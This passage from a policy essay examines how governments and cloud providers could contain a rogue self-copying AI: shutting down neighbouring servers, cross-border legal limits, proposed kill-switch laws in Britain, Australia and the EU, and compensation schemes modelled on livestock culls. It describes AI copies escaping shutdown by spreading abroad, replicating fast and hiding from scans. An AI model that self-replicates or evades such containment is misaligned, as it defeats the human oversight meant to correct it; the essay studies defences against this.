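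The British government proposed its own narrower amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to investigate AI security incidents and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and punish those that don't comply. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, complains in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, however, that the minister's announcement contained no new regulatory power. Smith and Polo may be judging different documents, but neither describes a power to close healthy servers.

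An Australian MP has also proposed a law that would require certain advanced AI systems to have a shutdown mechanism and let the government intervene in serious cases. It would pause construction of new AI data centres but let existing ones keep running. The Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* (2026) reports that the proposal is a private member's bill and that Parliament had not scheduled further debate.

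Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This power could stop a company from offering a dangerous model, but it wouldn't remove copies that other people had already downloaded, and it doesn't cover neighbouring hosts.

### Neighbours in another country

A ring can cross a border even when every host is one step from the index case. The FBI's PlugX warrants covered computers in the United States, but Sekoia had seen infected machines in more than 170 countries. Sekoia and the French authorities offered other governments the chance to clean machines in their own countries. This respected each country's laws, but it left machines infected in countries whose governments didn't take part.

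The Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, lets police in one member country access data in another without that country's permission only if the data is public or someone with lawful authority over it consents. Otherwise, they normally have to ask that country for help. Officials can ask for data to be preserved quickly, but preserving a server's data does not stop an AI copy running on it.

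John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that if an AI could copy itself, people might shut it down in one place and then find it in Russia, where they couldn't reach it. He considered this completely unrealistic for the most capable current models, which need massive data centres, but the experiments with smaller models suggest that hardware requirements won't always prevent it.

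Governments can sometimes pressure a foreign company instead of acting against its servers. Smith reports that a foreign developer could count as a critical supplier under the British clause if an energy company or data centre used its model. A company with British customers would have a reason to comply, but an anonymous person running a stolen copy abroad would not.

Shutdowns are also riskier for countries that depend on foreign companies. An American order to disable a model could interrupt hospitals and businesses in Britain, whose government may have no say in it. Some peers want Britain to have its own kill switch. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the objection that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. For a ring, governments may more urgently need to agree in advance whom to contact, what evidence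 to send and how long a temporary shutdown can last.

### What farmers were paid

The British government paid farmers for the animals it slaughtered in 2001. The law based the payment on a healthy animal's value just before slaughter and on an infected animal's value before it caught the disease. Farmers therefore didn't lose compensation by reporting sick animals, but reporting late could mean that some died before officials could value them.

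These payments came to about £1.1 billion, according to the National Audit Office, and farmers received about £200 million more for animals killed in welfare culls. In March 2001, the ministry introduced standard rates so that arguments over price wouldn't delay slaughter, but farmers could still ask for an individual valuation. The standard rates were generous and in practice became a minimum. This pushed valuations up and made compensation more expensive than the government had expected, although quick payment may have saved time.

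The payments didn't cover income that farmers lost while they had no animals. Farmers whose herds survived but couldn't be moved or sold often got nothing. Tourist businesses lost billions of pounds because the countryside was closed, and they received little compensation. A ring around a rogue copy could similarly harm many people who don't own any of the servers in it.

We can't tell from 2001 alone how much the payments encouraged reporting, because there was no comparison group of unpaid farmers. Better evidence comes from an American programme against scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, where Kuchler and Hamm (2000) found that farmers turned in more infected sheep when the government's payments were high compared with market prices. This suggests that payment encourages reporting, at least when owners can choose whether to report.

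Compensation doesn't persuade everyone to cooperate. Many British farmers resisted the contiguous cull even though they would have received the full value of their animals. Some had spent decades breeding a herd, and others didn't believe that their healthy cattle needed to die. Data can also be irreplaceable, but a shutdown doesn't have to destroy it, so server owners may be easier to persuade if they trust that they will get it all back.

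Generous payments can make infection profitable. In 2001 there were rumours that some farmers had infected their animals deliberately, though investigators never proved it. Computer owners might similarly neglect security because someone else will pay for an outage, or plant a copy on a failing company's servers to collect the compensation.

### Who would pay a cloud customer

Cloud customers currently have to rely mostly on their contracts and insurance for compensation. Amazon's standard agreement excludes lost profits and limits Amazon's liability to roughly what the customer paid for the service in the previous year. A shop that pays $1,000 a month and loses $50,000 of sales during a shutdown could therefore recover at most $12,000, and probably nothing if the agreement allowed the suspension.

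The dispute between Delta and CrowdStrike shows how far a customer's losses can exceed what a provider says it owes. Delta sued over losses of about $500 million, while CrowdStrike said their contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta proceed with claims including gross negligence. But a provider that carefully shut down a suspicious ring would be in a much stronger legal position than CrowdStrike, which sent out a faulty update.

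Insurance covers only part of such losses. Parametrix expected insurers to cover 10% to 20% of the large companies' losses from the CrowdStrike outage. Many policies start paying only after a service has been down for several hours, and a policy that covers an attack on the customer may not cover a precautionary shutdown by someone else.

A government order wouldn't necessarily change this, since the American bill contains no compensation clause. No-IP's customers were in a similar position in 2014. The settlement ended the dispute between the two companies, but neither mentioned any payment to customers in its public statements about it.

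Preemptive shutdowns give owners a good reason not to report a rogue copy. Suppose a company finds a copy on one server and could clean it for $5,000. If it reports the copy, responders shut down 20 of its other servers at a cost of $50,000 each, or $1 million in total. Even if a fund pays 90% of that, reporting still costs the company $100,000. Compensation helps, but the company may also need to know that responders will harden its healthy servers where possible instead of shutting them all down.

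Owners who clean a server secretly may also miss a stored copy, and nobody would warn the other companies the AI had reached. The earlier warning about coercion during the Ebola outbreak applies here too.

Britain's bird flu rules suggest one way to design the payments. The government compensates poultry farmers for healthy birds it kills, but not for birds that are already sick or dead. This rewards early reporting, because a farmer who waits has fewer healthy birds left. Since October 2022, the payment has depended on how many birds were healthy when officials planned the cull, so farmers no longer lose money when a slaughter team arrives late.

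A compensation fund for rogue AI incidents could similarly pay for healthy servers that responders shut down, but not for compromised ones. Owners would still have a reason to keep copies out, and a company that reported its first compromised server would be paid for more of the others, because more of them would still be healthy. This would work less well if owners couldn't tell which servers were healthy, or if a copy could hide from the scan that determined the payment.

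Deciding who should finance the fund is harder. The Next Web (2026) reports that European provider groups want the companies that request piracy blocks to be liable for collateral damage. Liability would give LaLiga a reason to count the losses it currently ignores. The same rule for rogue copies might make responders too cautious, because they would pay for every unnecessary shutdown while others received most of the benefit of a successful one. It seems better for the developer to pay if it let the copy escape, and for governments or an industry levy to cover the cost when nobody can identify who was responsible.

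A legal duty to report could also help, and Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider making AI incident reporting mandatory. How much it helped would depend on the deadline and on who had to report. The American bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, during which a copy that doubled every 12 hours could double 30 times. Polo warns that British reporting rules, if they come at all, might apply only to operators of essential services that fall victim to an incident. AI companies, which might be the first to notice a missing copy, would then have no duty to report it.
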